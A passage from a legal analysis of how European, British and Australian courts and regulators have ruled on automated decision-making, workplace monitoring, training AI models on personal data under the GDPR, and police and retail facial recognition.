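So the regulator lost in court but still achieved its aim, because of the timing. The first annulment came two weeks before the ban was to take effect, but by then AMS had deleted the data, and the authority's appeal left the legality of any new version in doubt for almost five more years. AMS could have kept the data only by risking that the authority would treat storage as a breach. A private company might have had more reason to take that risk than a public body that politicians and campaigners were already criticising.

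The authority has had less difficulty in cases where nobody reviews the score. On 25 September 2025, less than a month after its defeat over AMAS, it ruled against the credit agency KSV1870. A consumer had applied online to an energy supplier, which confirmed the application and then rejected it about a minute later. The authority reconstructed the process and found no human involvement in the rejection, according to datenschutz notizen's *Automated credit scoring under scrutiny in Europe*. It prohibited KSV1870 from calculating and passing on the complainant's scores for automated decisions without consent. Because this demand rested directly on SCHUFA, it is much harder to describe as stricter than the law.

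### Explaining the logic

An Austrian dispute also led the CJEU to clarify what people can learn about an automated decision. A mobile phone operator refused a customer a €10-a-month contract after an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. She asked how the check worked, and the data protection authority ordered Dun & Bradstreet to tell her. A court agreed that the company had not explained enough, but the city of Vienna declined to enforce the judgment. A Vienna court then asked the CJEU what the GDPR's right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" requires.

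The CJEU ruled in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22, 27 February 2025) that a company making an automated decision about a person must explain the procedure and principles it actually applied to that person's data to reach the result. A detailed description of every step is not enough, and neither is a complex formula, because most people could not understand it. It might be enough to tell the customer how far different data would have changed the result, for instance that she would have passed the credit check with two more years at the same address.

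The company had also relied on trade secrets. The CJEU held that the company must give the allegedly secret information to the authority or court, which then weighs the two sides' interests case by case. A national rule that normally refuses access whenever a trade secret is at stake is incompatible with the GDPR. Lawyers had argued for years over whether the GDPR gives people a right to an explanation, and the judgment settled the main point by confirming that it does.

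Courts have begun to apply the law on automated decisions, although slowly. On 28 May 2025 the Austrian Federal Administrative Court ruled on a complaint from December 2018 and found that a credit agency had given too little information about its automated decisions, according to PPC Land's *Austrian court mandates greater transparency in automated credit decisions*.

### Amazon's warehouses in Germany and France

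Managers who act on software measurements usually make the final decision themselves, so Article 22 of the GDPR rarely helps workers who object to monitoring. Regulators have to use other parts of the GDPR and national employment law, and under these they mostly have to argue about whether the employer needs the data. Two authorities tried this against Amazon, whose warehouse staff record their work with handheld scanners.

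In October 2020 the data protection authority of Lower Saxony prohibited Amazon from continuously collecting up-to-the-minute performance data at its warehouse in Winsen, near Hamburg. Amazon sued. The administrative court in Hanover held its hearing at the warehouse and annulled the order on 9 February 2023. The court accepted that Amazon needed the data to move workers between tasks when a bottleneck appeared, learn their longer-term strengths and weaknesses, and base feedback and staffing decisions on objective information. The monitoring was intrusive, but the staff knew about it and it recorded their work, not their private conduct or conversations.

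The judgment came from a court of first instance, which allowed an appeal because the question was important. Its legal basis was also weakened a few weeks later, when the CJEU cast doubt on a provision of Hessian law almost identical to the German employment data rule that the court had applied.

In December 2023, the French data protection authority, the CNIL, fined Amazon France Logistique €32 million (CNIL, *Employee monitoring*, 2024). It accepted that Amazon's business could justify the scanner system used to monitor warehouse workers as a whole, but objected to three indicators and to how long Amazon kept the data. Amazon appealed to the Conseil d'État, which reduced the fine to €15 million on 23 December 2025 (PPC Land, *France slashes Amazon's GDPR fine from €32M to €15M over warehouse monitoring*).

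| Practice | CNIL, 2023 | Conseil d'État, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Signalling an error when a worker scans an item less than 1.25 seconds after the last one | Unlawful, because it monitors work to the nearest second | Lawful, because it catches handling errors and sets no pace |
| Recording more than ten minutes of scanner inactivity | Unlawful, because workers might have to justify any pause | Lawful, because it starts only after a long pause and does not govern statutory breaks |
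| Recording shorter gaps | Unlawful, for the same reason | Lawful, because it covers only the time just before and after scheduled breaks |
| Keeping every worker's indicators for 31 days | Excessive; weekly totals would do | Excessive; Amazon did not show why it needed each one for so long |

Amazon did not contest the CNIL's findings that it had failed to inform temporary workers properly and had secured its video surveillance poorly.

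The CNIL and the Conseil d'État applied the same legitimate interest test to the indicators but struck the balance differently. The CNIL gave weight to the cumulative pressure on workers and to the many other measurements Amazon already had. *Minimised work surveillance exists under the GDPR*, a Wolters Kluwer commentary, puts the number of quality indicators at 43. The Conseil d'État looked at what each indicator recorded and when. Each indicator looks modest on its own, which may explain much of the difference.

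Around the time the CNIL fined it, Amazon said it would switch off the scan-speed signal and extend the inactivity threshold from 10 minutes to 30, SecurityWeek reported. The court later found both original practices lawful. Because Amazon chose to change its system while it appealed, workers may have had protection for up to two years that the law did not require. The court's reasoning does not oblige Amazon to keep those changes.

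In both countries, the authority failed to stop employers from measuring work in real time. The French ruling also limits how long an employer may keep the results, and it carries more weight because it came from the country's highest administrative court.

### What guidance on human involvement adds

The main European guidance on Article 22 predates all of these rulings. A group of national authorities adopted *Guidelines on Automated individual decision-making and Profiling* in 2017 and revised them in February 2018, and the EDPB, which replaced the group, endorsed them that May. Britain's Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) has added detail in its guidance on AI, and the Dutch authority consulted in 2025 on its own advice about meaningful human intervention. Some of what these regulators ask for is now law, but courts have not required all of it.

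The 2018 guidelines treated Article 22 of the GDPR as a prohibition when some lawyers still read it as a right that people had to invoke. The EU Court of Justice confirmed the guidelines' reading in SCHUFA, so the prohibition is now part of the legal minimum.

Under the guidelines, a company cannot avoid Article 22 by having someone routinely apply automated results without any real influence on them. The courts have taken a similar position. The SCHUFA test may even be stricter, because a bank may still draw strongly on a score when a clerk has some influence and occasionally overrules it.

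Under the guidelines, oversight is meaningful only if the person overseeing the decision has the authority and competence to change it. In 2025 the Austrian court treated the advisers' training and their power to correct the score as important evidence, but it did not rule that a system lacking either would always fail.

The guidelines expect a reviewer to consider all the relevant data, which no court has required. A loan officer who reads only the payslips and the score, but often overrules the score, might satisfy the SCHUFA test and still fall short of the guidelines.

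The GDPR requires an impact assessment for high-risk uses of data, and the guidelines ask companies to record in it how far a person is involved in the decision and at what stage. No ruling requires this record, but it would be useful in court. The Austrian case went back for a second hearing because nobody had established those facts.

Regulators' guidance goes furthest beyond court rulings on reviewers' time and workload and on monitoring. The Dutch authority warned that staff who work under time pressure, or cannot see how a system reached its result, may be unable to assess it properly. The ICO also expects reviewers to weigh up a recommendation and consider factors beyond it, and advises organisations to monitor whether they routinely agree with the system. The Austrian court counted monitoring in AMS's favour, but it did not accept the Austrian authority's fears about routine agreement.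 No court has set a minimum time for a review, so a company that gives staff thirty seconds per case cannot yet know whether it is breaking the law.

The guidelines advised companies to find simple ways to describe the reasons or criteria behind a decision, and did not expect them to disclose the full algorithm. *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* required a comprehensible explanation and added a procedure for trade secrets, so the older advice is, if anything, less demanding than the law.

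These comparisons apply to Article 22 as it stood when the courts ruled. The UK has since rewritten its version, and the European Commission has proposed changes to the EU's.

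## Training AI models on personal data

Article 22 governs how organisations use finished AI systems, but data protection law also applies earlier, when developers collect text and pictures for training. Much of this material consists of posts, comments and photos by people who were not asked for permission. Dutch, German and EU bodies have given different answers on whether legitimate interest can justify such training and on how to treat the special category data collected along with the rest.

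### The Dutch position on commercial interests

In 2019, the Dutch data protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (AP), rejected purely commercial interests. In its view, an interest counted only if a statute or a general legal principle protected it, and neither protects the wish to make money.

Under this reading, a company with only a commercial motive failed the first step of the test, before anyone considered whether it needed the data or how well it protected people. Filters, notices and opt-outs would therefore have made no difference for a commercial AI developer.

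The AP fined the Royal Dutch Lawn Tennis Association €525,000 for selling members' data to a sports retailer and a lottery operator. It also fined VoetbalTV, a company that filmed amateur football matches and showed them online, €575,000. VoetbalTV won its appeal in the Utrecht court in November 2020, and the Council of State, the highest Dutch administrative court, confirmed the result in July 2022, after the company had gone bankrupt. The Council found that the AP had wrongly treated VoetbalTV's interests as purely commercial, because the company also wanted to involve fans and help teams analyse their play. The Council therefore did not need to rule on whether a purely commercial interest can be legitimate, and the AP continued to hold that it cannot.

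In May 2024 the AP applied the same reading to scraping and told private organisations that the practice was almost always illegal. It allowed narrow exceptions, such as a hobby project shared with a few friends, or a company searching news sites for reports about itself. It also warned that posting something publicly does not mean consenting to scraping. This guidance left companies almost no lawful way to scrape the web to train a commercial chatbot.

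### What the Court of Justice kept strict

The Amsterdam court that heard the tennis association's appeal asked the Court of Justice (CJEU) about the AP's reading, and the CJEU rejected it on 4 October 2024 (C-621/22). The interest need only be lawful, and no statute has to name or protect it. The GDPR's preamble mentions direct marketing, a commercial interest, as a possible legitimate interest.

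The CJEU then turned to the steps that the AP had never needed to reach, and its comments on them mostly went against the association. The association could have intruded less by telling its members about the sale beforehand and asking whether they agreed. The Amsterdam court also had to consider whether people who join a tennis club expect it to sell their details to sponsors. One of the sponsors promoted gambling, which could harm some members. The CJEU left the decision on the fine to the Amsterdam court.

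These remarks matter more to AI developers than the point the AP lost. A tennis association can write to its members and ask for consent, but a company that scrapes forums has no list of the people concerned, so it can argue that asking was never a real alternative. A social network can contact its users. Meta e-mailed its users to tell them they could object to AI training, and it could have asked for consent in the same e-mail. Meta would presumably answer that far fewer people would agree than would fail to object, leaving it with too little data. But the tennis association would also have sold fewer names if it had asked first, and the CJEU still treated asking as a serious alternative. The reasoning therefore seems to be a bigger problem for companies that train on their own users' posts than for scrapers, although scraping usually surprises the people concerned more.

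The judgment removed the basis for the part of the AP's scraping guidance that relied on the 2019 reading. It did not affect the AP's warnings about public posts and special category data, which did not depend on that reading.

### The EDPB's opinion on AI models

While the tennis case was pending, Meta told the Irish authority that it planned to train its models on the public posts of European users, then postponed the plan in June 2024. In September the Irish authority asked the EDPB for an opinion to settle a common European position. The EDPB adopted Opinion 28/2024 on 17 December 2024. It covers whether a trained model is itself personal data, whether developers can rely on legitimate interest, and what follows if a developer trained a model unlawfully.

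The EDPB accepted that building a conversational assistant or a fraud detector can be a legitimate interest. On necessity, it pointed to anonymised and synthetic data as possible alternatives to personal data. In the balancing step, people's reasonable expectations depend on whether their posts were public, what privacy settings the site offered, and whether they had a direct relationship with the developer. Extra safeguards can tip the balance in the developer's favour.

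The opinion described a possible way for developers to train lawfully, but it did not confirm that any developer's training was lawful. Regulators could apply its list of factors and reach different conclusions, as those in Dublin and Hamburg soon did.

On unlawful training, the consequences depend on what is in the model and who uses it:

- If the model still contains personal data and its developer deploys it, the regulator must examine case by case whether the original breach makes the later use unlawful too.
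- If another company deploys such a model, that company should have checked, as far as its role allows, whether the developer trained it lawfully.
- If the developer has made the model truly anonymous, the GDPR no longer applies to the model's operation, and the earlier breach does not affect it.

The EDPB also reminded national authorities that they can order a developer to erase an unlawful dataset, or even the model. Its opinion did not address special category data. That was a large omission, because almost any large scrape picks up such data, which legitimate interest cannot cover.

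### When a model or a dataset stops being personal data

Developers benefit if a model is anonymous, because the GDPR does not apply to anonymous data. Under Opinion 28/2024, a model counts as anonymous only if there is an insignificant chance that someone could extract personal data about the people in the training set, or obtain it by asking the model questions. The assessment must cover every method that the developer or anyone else is reasonably likely to use. The EDPB rejected the argument that storing numerical parameters instead of text always makes a model anonymous.

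The CJEU also considered identifiability in *EDPS v SRB* (C-413/23 P), decided on 4 September 2025. The Single Resolution Board (SRB), the EU body that deals with failing banks, had collected comments from shareholders and creditors of Banco Popular, a Spanish bank. It replaced their names with codes and sent some of the comments to the consultancy Deloitte, but kept the information that linked the codes to names. Some of the people who had commented complained that the SRB had not told them it would share comments with Deloitte.

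The CJEU held that a personal opinion necessarily relates to the person who expresses it. The SRB could identify who wrote the coded comments, so they remained personal data for the SRB, whether or not they were personal data for Deloitte. The SRB had to decide what to tell people when it collected their comments, and that duty applied even though Deloitte saw only codes.

Suppose a developer replaces the names in its training data with codes and licenses the dataset to a university. The GDPR may not apply to the university if it has no reasonable way to identify the people in the dataset. The GDPR applies to the developer while it holds the original data, and the developer must still inform those people of who receives their data.

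The CJEU's *SRB* ruling limits what regulators can demand. The EDPB's draft Guidelines 02/2026 deal with anonymisation, and a regulator that treated coded data as personal in everyone's hands would now be asking for more than the CJEU does. How the ruling applies to an AI model is less clear. Opinion 28/2024 tests what anyone could reasonably extract from a model, but *SRB* suggests the same file could be personal data for one company and not for another. No court has yet reconciled the two approaches for a language model.

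### The Cologne court's ruling for Meta

Meta revived its plan in April 2025. Starting on 27 May, it would train its AI models on public content from adult users of Facebook and Instagram, including profile pictures, comments, photos and posts in public groups. The Irish authority consulted its counterparts and recommended further safeguards. It did not prohibit the training, but it told Meta to report in October on how well the safeguards worked.

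The North Rhine-Westphalia consumer organisation Verbraucherzentrale NRW applied on 12 May for an injunction to stop Meta from training AI on users' public content. The Higher Regional Court in Cologne refused it on 23 May (15 UKl 2/25). The application did not cover users' conversations with Meta's AI, which Meta also planned to use.

The judges applied the three-step test for legitimate interest. They accepted Meta's interest in an assistant adapted to regional habits, and considered it concrete because training was about to start. The consumer organisation argued that Meta had to show a need for every item of data. It suggested that Meta could instead use synthetic data, anonymised data, or only conversations with the AI, but the judges found none of the alternatives reliable enough. They reasoned that because the EDPB had accepted that legitimate interest can support training, a court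 must not impose conditions that no developer could meet.

In the balancing step, the judges gave considerable weight to the interests of the people whose data would be used. A model can memorise and repeat personal data, nobody can fully explain how it works, and later deletion is possible only to a limited extent. Adults post photos of children, and schools and clubs cannot object on behalf of the people in their posts. Above all, the judges found that users had reason to expect AI training only for content posted from 26 June 2024, when Meta had first planned to begin. They refused to infer an earlier expectation from the industry's practice of scraping the web, and pointed out that Meta's own terms prohibited scraping.

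The judges still ruled for Meta. They relied on what users could expect for newer posts, and on users' chance to object within about six weeks or make the content private for older ones. For people who appear in other users' posts and cannot object, they relied on the low risk of harm. The content was already public, a single mention tends to disappear in a very large dataset, and Meta took steps to de-identify the material. These steps covered items such as names, phone numbers, bank details and number plates, according to heise online's *Cologne ruling*, but faces in photos stayed recognisable.

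Counting the opt-out for older posts as an extra safeguard is odd, because the GDPR already gives people a right to object. Meta's opt-out does go somewhat further, since it required no reasons, while the statutory right depends on reasons connected with the person's particular situation. But an opt-out protects only people who notice it, and someone who left a Facebook account open but has not checked it since 2015 probably did not.

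### Health data in posts about other people

The judges had no doubt that the training data would contain special category (sensitive) data. They also cited a strict rule from the CJEU's judgment against Meta in *Bundeskartellamt* (C-252/21, 2023). Under that rule, if a company collects sensitive and ordinary data together and cannot separate them at the time of collection, a single sensitive item brings the whole dataset under the ban on processing such data, unless an exception applies.

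An exception covers what people write about their own health in a public account, because they have manifestly made that information public. It does not cover what they write about a friend, since only the friend can give up that protection.

To get past this obstacle, the Cologne court relied on *GC and Others* (C-136/17), a 2019 CJEU judgment. Four people had asked Google to remove links that appeared in searches for their names, including links to reports about a criminal conviction. The CJEU held that the prohibition on sensitive data applies to search engines, but only within the operator's "responsibilities, powers and capabilities". In practice, the operator has to check a link when the person concerned asks. The Cologne court reasoned that a developer that does not set out to collect sensitive data is in a similar position. The prohibition therefore needed "activation", which meant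 the friend would have to ask Meta to remove the information from the post or the training data.

The comparison with search engines has an important weakness, because a developer cannot remove a sentence from a trained model the way a search engine can drop a link as soon as it accepts a request. The judges acknowledged this but answered that the danger to any individual was small.

The judges also relied on the AI Act. EU lawmakers wanted Europe to lead in AI and knew that large models need huge amounts of data, yet they created no special permission to use sensitive data for general training. The judges concluded that lawmakers must have thought such training was already possible. The lack of a special permission supports the opposite conclusion at least as well. The AI Act leaves the GDPR untouched, and it narrowly permits the use of sensitive data to test high-risk systems for bias,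 so its drafters could have written an exception for general training if they had wanted one.

*AI hot mess*, law professor Pesch's account of the case, calls this "the most irritating part of the judgment". It argues that legitimate interest cannot justify using special category data, and that a general-purpose model may later be used for hiring or official decisions, where hidden information about health or ethnicity could do harm. The judges did not quite rely on legitimate interest, since they held that the prohibition was not yet active, but the result for the friend is much the same.

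### How far the Cologne ruling reaches

Freshfields' *Higher Regional Court of Cologne backs Meta's AI training* (2025) calls the ruling a landmark, but it was an interim ruling made eleven days after the application. The judges examined the case only summarily, and Meta had to show only that its factual claims were more likely true than not. The judges could not refer questions to the CJEU in urgent proceedings, and they wrote that a court hearing the full case would have to consider referring questions about sensitive data. The ruling ended the urgent case but left the consumer organisation free to bring a full one.

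The evidence was also thin. Pesch, who spoke to two people present at the hearing, reports that the court relied on informal statements by a Meta product director and a one-page press release that the Irish authority published the night before. Both sources said the judges had signalled a different outcome in court. This suggests that the judges found the case closer than the result implies, but it doesn't prove anything improper, since one source was involved on the consumer organisation's side and judges may change their minds after a hearing.

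The judges also had to decide whether Meta broke the EU's Digital Markets Act, which stops the largest platforms from combining personal data across their services without consent. They held that putting Facebook and Instagram posts into one training set counts as "combining" only if the company links the data of the same person. Again, they had no time to ask the European Commission for its view.

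A Dutch foundation asked another German court, the Higher Regional Court in Schleswig, to stop the training after it had begun. The court dismissed the application on 12 August 2025 because it came too late to be urgent. According to the Hamburg data protection authority, which gave evidence there, the judges made clear at the hearing that they only partly shared the Cologne court's view of the legal basis.

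### What Hamburg told the court

The Cologne judges invited Hamburg's authority, which supervises Meta's German office, to give its view. In the judgment, the authority appears to largely agree with the court. But noyb's *Meta AI* (2025), published on the day of the ruling, emphasised that at the hearing the authority had revealed an urgent procedure against Meta's training.

Both accounts are correct but incomplete, and the later annual report of the Hamburg data protection authority (HmbBfDI), *Tätigkeitsbericht Datenschutz 2025*, reconciles them. In it, the authority says it told the court that legitimate interest can in principle support AI training if effective safeguards protect people. It did not accept this for "historical" posts, which users published before they could have foreseen the training. It also doubted that a right to object is enough to protect special category data.

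| Question | Hamburg authority | Cologne court |
|---|---|---|
| Can legitimate interest support AI training? | Yes, in principle | Yes |
| From when could users expect it? | Rather from 27 May 2025 | From 26 June 2024 |
| May Meta use older posts? | No | Yes, because users could object |

In July 2024 the authority had argued that language models contain no personal data, but Pesch reports that its commissioner, Thomas Fuchs, abandoned this view at the hearing.

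The urgent procedure relied on the one-stop shop's exception for provisional measures. noyb described it as a move against both Meta and the Irish authority. Hamburg had only sent Meta a letter asking for its comments, in preparation for a possible ban in Germany. According to the law firm Taylor Wessing (2025), Meta had to reply by 26 May, one day before training was due to start.

Hamburg dropped the procedure on 27 May, after the court had refused the injunction and the Irish authority had publicly accepted the training. Hamburg says the two authorities had seemed to agree that Meta could not use historical posts, but the Irish authority changed its assessment a few days before the start of training, after what Hamburg calls minor concessions. Hamburg consulted the other German authorities and decided to wait for a common European assessment. *Meta can start AI training in Germany, Hamburg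 data watchdog says* (Brandstätter, 2025) reports that Fuchs told the news service MLex that a German ban would not be suitable "for resolving differing assessments for Europe as a whole".

He had not changed his mind about the law. In Computer Weekly's *Meta AI training will be challenged at Europe’s highest court*, he said that the training should stop and that the CJEU would eventually decide. He also expected other companies to conclude that if Meta can rely on legitimate interest, they probably can too. In its annual report, his authority complains that the urgent proceedings made the training look legitimate, and that the data of millions of users is now permanently in the model. It adds that the Irish authority's report, announced for October 2025, had still not appeared.

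Hamburg's demand failed without a final ruling against it, because a provisional ban lasts three months at most and the lead authority disagreed with Hamburg. The legal question remained unresolved, which benefited Meta.

### The draft guidelines on web scraping

The EDPB addressed special category data again on 7 July 2026, when it adopted draft Guidelines 03/2026 on scraping for generative AI and opened them to public comment. The guidelines cover companies that take data from outside sources, directly or through a contractor. They do not cover a company's use of personal data it already holds, as in the Cologne case, though the EDPB notes that the GDPR still applies to such use.

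Under the draft, a developer collecting ordinary personal data should set precise collection criteria beforehand and filter out unnecessary categories, such as bank transactions and location data. The developer should skip sites used mainly by minors and sites that clearly oppose scraping through a CAPTCHA or a robots.txt file (which lists what automated visitors may collect). During and after collection, the developer should remove items recognisable by their format, such as phone numbers, and replace real data with synthetic data where feasible.

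These measures help a developer comply with the GDPR's rule against collecting more data than necessary. If the developer's interests do not yet outweigh those of the people concerned, it can take further measures, such as leaving out pages that require a login, publishing an updated list of the sites it scrapes, or keeping an opt-out list that people can join before collection begins.

In one EDPB example, a company that gathers public voice recordings to build a voice generator and takes no further precautions cannot rely on legitimate interest. In another, a text developer will generally pass the balancing test if it uses only freely accessible material that people have manifestly made public, respects copyright, limits memorisation and lists its sources. Most large training sets fall between these two cases, so the examples give limited guidance.

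For special category data the EDPB relies, like the Cologne court, on *GC and Others*, but it sets several conditions. The scraping must be relevantly similar to what a search engine does. Any sensitive data must be incidental, and it must be difficult or impossible for the developer to tell how much of it there is. The developer must also act within its "responsibilities, powers and capabilities", which, for the EDPB, includes at least the following:

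1. Before collection, it filters out special category data and avoids sites that structurally contain it.
2. After collection, it deletes such data as soon as it identifies any, and also when a person plausibly reports some.
3. During development, it makes the data hard to extract, tests the model and filters its output.
4. After release, it monitors the output and acts at once if sensitive data appears.

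The same CJEU judgment has been read to impose two very different duties. The Cologne court let Meta wait for a request from the person concerned, while the EDPB's draft requires a scraper to do most of the work before anyone asks. One argument for the EDPB's reading is that a developer chooses its sources and has months to filter them before training, so it can do much more than an operator answering search queries. However, the CJEU tied the search engine's duty to a person's request and did not address filtering in advance.

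The EDPB's first condition also looks fragile. A search engine points to a page that someone else publishes, while a language model writes new text and may invent illnesses for people as well as repeat reported ones. If a court finds the two activities too different, the developer cannot rely on *GC and Others*, however carefully it filtered.

### A public post about a friend's illness

Suppose Marta wrote in a public Facebook post in 2022 that her friend Jonas had started chemotherapy. Meta uses the post to train an AI model, and another company later scrapes a copy from an open website.

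| Approach | Meta's use | The outside scraper's use |
|---|---|---|
| Dutch AP, 2019 and 2024 | Unlawful if Meta's interest is purely commercial | Almost always unlawful |
| CJEU rulings on sensitive data, read literally | Unlawful, because Jonas did not publish the information | Unlawful, for the same reason |
| EDPB Opinion 28/2024 | Depends on necessity and balance; health data left open | Also depends, and a lack of safeguards counts against the scraper |
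| Cologne court, 2025 | Lawful until Jonas asks for removal | Undecided |
| EDPB draft Guidelines 03/2026 | Not covered | Lawful only if the scraper meets the conditions for incidental data and the balancing test |

The Cologne court's reasoning on sensitive data could extend to the scraper, because it relied on the needs of AI training in general. Its balancing of interests would be harder to apply, because the judges thought that scraping would intrude much more on people, since Meta's safeguards would not cover it. People who see Meta's notice can object in the app, but they rarely learn that an unknown company has copied a forum.

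The literal reading would protect Jonas most, because nobody could use the sentence without his explicit consent or another exception. The Cologne judges rejected this reading because it would prevent developers from training large models on mass data in Europe. That is a strong practical objection, but the CJEU has already refused to make the prohibition depend on whether a company was looking for sensitive information. If it applied the same reasoning to AI training, even the EDPB's draft would require less than the law does. A proposed GDPR article on AI training may change the law before the CJEU decides the question.

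In any case, Jonas can do little in practice. The Hamburg authority's *Meta starts AI training with personal data* (HmbBfDI, 2025) explains that a user's objection does not cover posts about that user on other people's accounts. Jonas can ask Marta to object or take the post down, but only if he knows it exists. If he finds out after training, Meta would leave the post out of future training runs, according to what it told the Cologne court. The information about his illness would then fade from later models but remain in the dataset used to train the first one.

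## Facial recognition before courts and tribunals

Scraped photographs, unlike scraped text, let software measure a person's face and then find that person in other pictures or in the street. The GDPR treats facial data as special category data when someone uses it to identify a person, and privacy laws elsewhere have similar rules. Regulators in Europe, Australia and Canada have told police forces, a retailer and a search company to stop matching faces or to add safeguards, with mixed results in court.

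### How face matching works

Facial recognition software converts a picture of a face into a template, a list of numbers that describes its features. It compares this template with others and gives each pair a similarity score. If the score passes the operator's chosen threshold, the software reports a match. In live facial recognition, cameras scan passers-by and compare them with a watchlist of people the operator is looking for. An officer or guard normally looks at the two pictures before acting.

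A false match occurs when the faces of two different people score above the threshold. A higher threshold produces fewer false matches but misses more of the people on the watchlist. Suppose the cameras scan 50,000 people and the software wrongly matches one in 10,000, giving about five false alerts. If 20 people on the watchlist walk past and the software recognises them all, a fifth of the alerts are wrong. If only two walk past, five alerts out of seven are wrong. So the reliability of an alert depends partly on where the police put the cameras and whom they put on the watchlist. The British police cases were mostly about those two choices.

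### The Hamburg G20 database

After the riots at the G20 summit in July 2017, Hamburg's police collected about 32,000 image and video files from police cameras, suburban railway stations, the internet and members of the public. They used software to make a template of every face it could find. This reversed the usual arrangement, because the database held faces from the crowd and the police searched it for one suspect at a time. A prosecutor had to order each search, and an officer checked the results by eye.

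On 18 December 2018, Johannes Caspar, then Hamburg's data protection commissioner, ordered the police to delete the templates. He objected that thousands of people were in the database only because they had taken a train or joined a demonstration, and that templates made it possible to reconstruct their movements and contacts. He did not object to the police keeping the original footage. The police relied on a general clause in Germany's data protection statute, which lets them use biometric data when this is strictly necessary for their work. The GDPR does not cover criminal investigations, which come under a separate EU directive. Caspar considered the clause far too vague for such an intrusion. He thought parliament had to specify the offences, the material and the period covered, and add protections such as a judge's approval.

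The city's administrative court, the Verwaltungsgericht Hamburg (2019), annulled the order on 23 October 2019. It objected mainly that Caspar had assessed what the police might do with the templates, when the law let him act only against what they were doing. The police had not linked the database to any other, and they searched it only in individual investigations. The court also thought the templates strictly necessary because officers would have needed years to view the footage themselves, a point Caspar had not disputed.

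The court was equally critical of his argument about the vague clause. His role was to check whether the police complied with data protection law, and the court doubted that he could ever refuse to apply an act of parliament because he thought it unconstitutional. At the very least, he should first have applied it properly to the facts. Even if he had been right about the clause, the court said, he should have considered milder measures than deletion, such as automatic logs of every access, written rules for searches and proof that the police eventually deleted the data.

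The court's reasoning about actual use has a weakness because it relied on limits that the police could have changed without telling anyone. The police had never drawn up the formal document that should have set the database's purpose and limits, and the prosecutor had given only an oral instruction to restrict searches to medium and serious crime.

Meanwhile, the police had run 92 searches after the deletion order, out of 782 in total, according to *Face recognition after G20* (2019). In May 2020 they deleted the database after all, according to *Polizei Hamburg* (2020), after the commissioner raised concerns about how they logged access to it.

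The commissioner still wanted the judgment overturned. HmbBfDI's *Tätigkeitsbericht Datenschutz 2022* (2023) reports that the higher administrative court granted leave to appeal on 15 December 2022, because no senior court had settled how far the commissioner may examine the legal basis for another public body's actions. HmbBfDI's *Tätigkeitsbericht Datenschutz 2023* (2024) records that the proceedings ended the next year, so that question remains open. As with the Austrian job-seeker algorithm, the data disappeared even though the regulator had lost.

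### Bridges and the London police

In Britain, Ed Bridges, a civil liberties campaigner from Cardiff, made an argument much like Caspar's and won. He sued South Wales Police after its cameras scanned him in the street and at a protest. Under Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, the state may interfere with private life only "in accordance with the law", which means the rules must be public and clear enough that officers cannot decide as they please.

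The Court of Appeal ruled in Bridges's favour in August 2020. It found that officers had too much freedom to choose where to use the cameras and whom to put on the watchlist, which could include people who were only of possible interest for intelligence. The force's data protection impact assessment was deficient, and the force had not taken reasonable steps to find out whether the software was biased by race or sex. Bridges lost on proportionality, because the judges considered the effect on each passer-by negligible and refused to multiply it by the size of the crowd.

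The ICO, Britain's data protection authority, intervened in the case. In 2019 it had called for a binding statutory code on police use of the technology. The judgment did not require one. A force could meet the court's main objection by tightening its own policies.

A lawsuit against London's Metropolitan Police tested how tight a facial recognition policy has to be. On 23 February 2024, officers near London Bridge stopped Shaun Thompson, a Black community worker, after the software matched him with his brother, who was on the watchlist. The officers doubted they had the right man but still made him prove his identity, and threatened to arrest him when he refused to give fingerprints. Thompson and Silkie Carlo, the director of the campaign group Big Brother Watch, sued in May. The police, who had already decided to review their policy, accepted that parts of it were unclear and published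 a new one in September 2024. They also agreed to pay Thompson a settlement.

The claimants then challenged the new policy. They used an analysis of its criteria by the mathematician Martin Utley, an expert witness, to argue that officers could still choose almost any busy part of London. The Equality and Human Rights Commission, Britain's equality regulator, intervened after saying publicly that it considered the policy unlawful.

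On 21 April 2026, the High Court (Holgate and Farbey, 2026) dismissed a challenge to the Metropolitan Police's facial recognition policy in *R (Thompson and Carlo) v Commissioner of Police for the Metropolis*. The judges asked whether the policy let officers make arbitrary decisions, meaning decisions based on whim, malice or personal preference. A policy can pass that test and still allow cameras in a large part of the city. The claimants chose not to argue proportionality, which would have tested whether such wide use is justified. They also accepted that the police have the power to use the technology.

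Page (2026), in *The legality of police live facial recognition policy*, points out how much this narrow framing left unanswered. Local Government Lawyer's *High Court upholds Metropolitan Police live facial recognition policy* reports that there was also no separate claim under the equality duty, although that duty had helped Bridges win. The Record's *UK court determines police use of live facial recognition legal* goes too far in reporting that police can now use the cameras nationwide, because the judges ruled on one force's policy and stressed that the merits of the technology were not their concern.

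Carlo said after the ruling that she and Thompson planned to appeal, and Big Brother Watch began raising money for the appeal. The police credit the cameras with 2,100 arrests since 2024. That figure would matter in a dispute about proportionality, although a court would also need to know how many of these people officers would have arrested without the cameras.

### Bunnings in Australia

The hardware chain Bunnings used facial recognition in 62 Australian stores at various times between 2018 and 2021. The system checked the face of everyone who entered against a database of people Bunnings considered high-risk. In November 2024 the Privacy Commissioner, Carly Kind, found that this broke the Privacy Act. Monash University's *Bunnings decision may open door to facial recognition surveillance free-for-all* lists her findings: customers had not consented, signs were unclear or missing, staff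 training and written policies were inadequate, and the system did more than was reasonably necessary to deal with crime.

Under Australian law, an organisation generally needs consent to collect biometric data. One exception applies when it suspects serious wrongdoing and reasonably believes it must collect the data to take appropriate action. Kind thought Bunnings did not qualify. The company asked the Administrative Review Tribunal to review the decision. The tribunal can examine the evidence afresh and replace the regulator's decision with its own.

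On 4 February 2026 the tribunal set aside the finding on consent. Bright Law's *Case note* says the tribunal regarded the system as a suitable and effective response to crime by repeat offenders. According to LSJ's *When is facial recognition technology lawful*, the tribunal accepted Kind's method for deciding whether the exception applies but disagreed with her about the facts. Bunnings had evidence of repeated violence, threats and serious theft in its stores.

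The tribunal upheld two of the main findings made by the regulator, the OAIC. Bunnings had not told customers properly about the system, and it should have carried out a "formal, structured and documented" assessment of the privacy risks. The OAIC presented the ruling as reaffirming the law's main protections. It has since rewritten its advice to retailers to follow the ruling, but still describes the bar for using the technology as high.

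The fear of a "free-for-all" in the Monash article seems exaggerated, since a shop without similar evidence of violence could not easily use the same exception. But the ruling leaves ordinary customers little choice. Bunnings must tell people that it scans their faces, and anyone who objects can only shop elsewhere. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission had obtained more through a settlement in which the pharmacy chain Rite Aid accepted a five-year ban on the technology.

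### Clearview AI and the reach of British and European law

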